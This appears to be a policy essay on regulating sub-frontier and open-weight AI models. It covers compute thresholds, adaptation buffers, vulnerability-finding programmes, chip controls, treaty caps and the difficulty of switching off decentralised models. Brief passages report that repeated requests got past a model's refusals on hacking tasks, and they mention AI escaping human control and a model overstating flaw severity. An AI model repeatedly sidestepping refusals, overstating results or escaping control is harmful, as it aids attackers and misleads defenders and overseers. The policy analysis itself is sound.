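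Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected thresholds to fail for a related reason. He thought pre-training on ever more data was reaching its limits and reasoning would drive progress instead. OpenAI's record of rapidly falling pre-training loss in 2026 counts against his first claim. But if better methods rather than more compute caused that fall, his conclusion about thresholds becomes stronger, because compute is then an even weaker guide to what a model can do.

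### Why regulate only the frontier?

California's legislators knew their law would leave some models out. They wrote that they wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The main argument for laws aimed at frontier developers is that new dangers usually appear at the frontier first. If a frontier developer has to assess a new model and report what it finds, governments and companies get some time to prepare before others can download a similar model. For hacking, they would have about four to seven months, based on the recent lag between frontier and downloadable models.

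The usefulness of this warning depends on who receives it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. A hospital or software company that needs to defend itself might therefore learn little.

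Exempting small developers also spares a company like Arcee from diverting scarce staff to compliance, which a frontier company can hire a department to handle. If a law is mainly meant to uncover new risks, regulators lose little by exempting a developer whose models resemble those that frontier companies assessed a year earlier. The case for exemption is much weaker if the law is meant to prevent harm, because an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the fewest safeguards.

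### Should the thresholds move?

The Commission has to adjust the EU threshold as technology changes. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

A threshold has to rise to follow the frontier but fall to follow a fixed level of danger. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the largest runs grow fivefold a year while algorithms improve 2.8-fold.

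| Purpose | Yearly change | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep covering only the largest runs | 5 times higher | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Keep covering the same capability | 2.8 times lower | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,700. California's law calls for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold. The EU also compares models with the most advanced ones. Updating California's or the EU's threshold as intended would therefore probably exclude more sub-frontier models.

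A threshold could rise automatically if it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so a smaller developer might not know whether it was covered. In its review, California has to consider this problem, including whether developers can tell before training starts that a model will be covered and whether outsiders can check.

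### Could a law test for dangerous capabilities instead?

A capability test would address the danger directly. It could cover a small model that is good at hacking and leave out a large one that isn't. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP already allows something like this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts don't agree on which capabilities are dangerous or how to measure them. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new legal duties.

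That last objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a government can download them and run its own tests. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have both done this. But these tests happen after release, when nobody can recall the weights. Somebody also has to choose which models to test, and Caputo expects that a regulator with limited staff would fall back on the compute threshold.

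### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on how much they spend. Their example rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. OpenAI would easily qualify, but Arcee would have to spend fifty times what it spent on its four models to be covered.

They argue that such a rule would need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It could also cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as a rival stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems. Regulators wouldn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since a company could report regularly on everything it was training and using.

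The state laws already regulate the company as well as the model. A model's compute brings a company under the law, but the company then has to describe how it manages risks from internal use and protects unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But their spending test would cover a heavily funded developer with no sales, whereas the states' revenue test would excuse it from most duties.

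A company might try to avoid a spending limit by dividing its costs among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies can afford frontier research that any attempt would be obvious. Goemans and colleagues object that strict entry requirements could protect established companies from competition, and that internal risk management could become form-filling.

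Goemans and colleagues point out that rules for large companies also do little about open-weight models and decentralised projects. A $1 billion spending threshold would exclude most developers that have trained models with 10^24 FLOP, and nearly everyone who modifies those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think frontier companies would still need special rules if many people had dangerous models, but admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

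## What can governments do about capabilities that many can train?

Governments probably can't stop a capability from spreading once many developers can train it, but they often have advance warning. Most new capabilities appear in frontier models months before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

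Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Governments can watch the frontier by watching a few very large training runs, but to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, they have to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

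Heim and Pilz call the same interval a "critical period". They suggest that leading developers use it to warn governments and build defences, because those developers have stronger models than the attackers and can run more copies of them.

Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Toner supports both, but says preparation may still fail if several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that adaptation would protect against AI systems that escape human control.

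### Did defenders use the time in 2026?

Software security offers the best test so far. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Going by the House committees' report, these organisations had about five months before a Zhipu model caught up.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security company VulnCheck has analysed the ledger several times, including in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

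| | Around the start of September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Anthropic says it found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The widely reported figure of 217 fixes (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*) is probably too low. Anthropic already claimed 421 fixes on its own dashboard in September, and VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. There could be many of these, since Anthropic said in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had contained over five times as many patches as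 usual.

Even twice as many fixes would leave most of the findings unresolved, because people have to check them. In Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take:

(29,000 − 6,000) ÷ 1,000 a month = 23 months

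That is three to six times as long as the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that sign up, which VulnCheck says shifts the checking to their maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. In one comparison, it rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

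Defenders therefore got more warnings than they could act on. In the next such period, paying for reviewers and maintainers might help defenders more than giving them a better model a month earlier.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software for directing AI agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools are easy to detect for now because they make so many attempts.

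Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The reports are compatible if attackers mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. Organisations that had left those weaknesses unfixed for years would probably have gained little from a few more months of warning.

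Low prices make such attacks easy to repeat. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

The next buffer before a frontier capability spreads has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could do the same in the first half of 2027. However, AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps.

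### Where preparation may not be enough

Nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software patch, which can reach millions of computers in a day. Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI may be much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine, even when the defending government has far more computing power than the attacker. Heim and Pilz also think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers.

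In biology there may also be no buffer. Heim and Pilz point out that a specialised model that takes little compute to train, such as one that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host, could help someone develop a weapon. A small group could build such a model before any frontier company had tested for the danger.

To turn a design into a weapon, an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and governments can control some of these. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. These measures work whichever model the attacker used. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers them only as illustrations. Some could take too long, since a new class of drugs takes years to develop and the buffer may last only months.

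Some of that time has already passed. OpenAI said in early 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The lack of refusals doesn't show that the model's answers would be enough to make a weapon.

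### How little computing does misuse take?

For some crimes, attackers already have all the computing they need. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the computing behind four campaigns that used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based them on real events:

- emails impersonating colleagues, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million
- automated accounts like those that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the Brexit referendum
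- phone calls in a cloned voice
- about 100,000 fake nude images, of the kind criminals use for blackmail

Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and sound, and measured how much processing each piece took on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip. He then ran simulations with different model sizes, message lengths and timescales, and multiplied the highest estimates by ten to allow for steps he had left out. One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle a large part of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle more than the highest estimate for any campaign.

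Small models are also improving. Puri collected results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that some developers tune their models to these tests.

The simulations show that an attacker could afford to generate the material, but not that it would fool anyone. Puri cites other studies as evidence that it could. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified fake photographs of faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

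Puri argues that governments can't solve this by lowering compute thresholds, because five ordinary workloads he examined all need more computing than the harmful campaigns. His own figures don't quite support that. If a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each, at two operations per parameter for each token, it would need:

2 × 7 × 10^9 × 65,000 × 75 ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations

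His estimates for predicting protein structures (10^17 to 10^18) and training a recommendation system (10^18 to 10^19) are indeed higher. But his estimates for a day of transcription at a call centre (10^13 to 10^14) and a day of email screening at a large company (10^14 to 10^15) are lower. His conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to prevent the posts would also prevent a lot of ordinary research.

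### Controlling chips and tracking their owners

Export controls on chips can limit how many countries and companies compete at the frontier. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls remain relevant even if training spreads across many sites, because training over slow connections doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. They suggest extending the controls to memory speed and the connections inside servers.

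The strongest objection to chip controls is that sub-frontier developers need too few chips for enforcers to notice. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 of Nvidia's B200s, less than 0.01% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity. Someone who downloads a model needs fewer still. Controls can slow a country's largest developers and so lengthen the buffer, but they can't keep an existing capability from spreading.

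Governments could also track who owns large amounts of computing power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites Heim and Pilz as saying that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across several sites. A government could follow these companies' chip purchases. Companies that rent out computing power already record how much their customers use. A secret network of data centres would be hard to hide because it would need large buildings and new cables.

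A developer could try to avoid detection by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees all of it. DiLoCo and similar methods make this easier because the machines exchange updates less often. INTELLECT-1's participants did so only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice such a run, and reinforcement learning would leave even less traffic to detect. Splitting a run is less of a threat to tracking at the frontier, where the number of chips would still reveal the developer. Tracking would be much harder below the frontier, since at least 21 organisations have trained models with over 10^24 FLOP and a run of that size can cost a few million dollars.

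### Restricting open-weight models or what people do with them

A government could require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, or make the developer wait. The argument for acting before release is that no measure works well afterwards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. AISI explains that publishing the weights permanently gives up these options. Safeguards built into the model may not help much either. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

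The main problem is jurisdiction. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an American or European rule wouldn't stop their release. Some criminals don't rely on well-known developers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which sellers offered on criminal forums in early 2025 as a tool that was built for cyberattacks and runs on private machines. The NCSC has reported that access to closed models is resold, which suggests that attackers would have alternatives if open-weight models disappeared.

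Limits on buying are easier to enforce, because a government can bar its agencies and contractors from using certain models. That might protect sensitive systems from hidden flaws or reduce dependence on a foreign supplier. But attackers don't buy anything, so purchasing rules would affect companies like Airbnb without reducing misuse.

If governments regulate use, they don't have to decide which models to restrict. Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever software the criminal uses, and governments can place duties on businesses that an attacker needs, such as DNA suppliers and banks. However, someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this makes it impossible to detect when people use a model to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Prosecution may deter a fraudster who hopes to keep the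 money, but in a mass killing it would come only after people had died.

### Could a treaty cap training?

A treaty with a very low cap on training compute would do more than any of these measures, because it could stop new dangerous capabilities from appearing at the frontier. If countries banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for example, every frontier company would have to stop such runs, and so would smaller developers such as Arcee.

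A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. If they kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the cap would have to fall as follows to keep preventing the same capability:

- after three years, 10^24 ÷ 2.8³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1 used
- after five years, 10^24 ÷ 2.8⁵ ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $16,000 at the price used earlier for Talkie

Inspectors would then have to watch university departments and groups of volunteers, much as in Toner's uranium example. The decline would probably be slower under a treaty, because researchers couldn't test new methods in large training runs. But the treaty wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded.

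The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more general objection in an essay on extraordinary government interventions. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It has been somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Large clusters of chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training, so a cap just below the frontier might be enforceable. The objection is much stronger against a cap low enough to cover sub-frontier models.

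Countries might find it easier to cooperate against misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists than to agree on a cap, since they would not have to limit their own training. American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have considered whether their governments could coordinate in this way.

### Can anyone switch off a model that many people hold?

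Nobody could recall an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments would still have some control, because running millions of copies takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres. A government could order those data centres to stop running the model. It would have far more trouble finding a single copy on a private server, and a single copy might be enough for a hacker.

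A network without a central coordinator could remove even that control. Its participants would find each other directly, check each other's work and replace any machine that went offline, so a government would have no company to give orders to and no single site to close. If the participants earned money from the model, many would also have a reason to keep it running.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, described this "no-off problem" in 2024 but argued that shared control lowers the overall risk from powerful AI. Under his proposal, outsiders could see how a model was being trained, participants would govern it together and no company could decide alone how to use it. His argument is strongest if the danger is that a few companies or governments abuse the best models. It is weaker if the danger comes from the model itself or from a small group of users, because stopping it would need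 many people who may disagree to cooperate. Kryś and colleagues say the people working on decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

The projects so far don't test Long's claim. Pluralis could have stopped the training of Pluralis-8B by switching off its own machines, and the dispute at Bittensor showed how much power one person can have over a network with many contributors.

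### The case for wider access

Some of the arguments for letting more people train and run capable models are much better supported than others.

Of the benefits of downloadable models, outside research has the most direct evidence. AISI says some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to a model's weights. Defenders can use downloadable models too. Aspen Digital cites evaluations by two security companies in which GLM-5.2 compared well with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. A company can run such a model without sending its code to anyone else.

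There is also good evidence that wider access helps people build models for particular languages. SK Telecom, the Swiss universities and the Japanese LLM-jp project have all trained their own. These models give local users an alternative that a foreign company can't withdraw, though they may not serve those users better than the latest frontier model does.

Kryś and colleagues hope that decentralised training could use private data, such as conversations and records from cars, without the owners having to hand it over. Thomson Reuters improved a model for its own work by training it on its own text, but that was one company using data it already held. None of the large training runs over the internet described here shows that many owners would pool their private data, or that the finished model would keep it private.

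The argument about power is the hardest to assess. Open-weight models already give customers an alternative, which limits what a frontier company can charge or forbid. They don't give customers as much power as the frontier companies, which still have the best models and far more chips to run them on. Wider access would probably do more to protect people from a company that raises its prices or cuts off their service than from one that uses a much stronger model against them.
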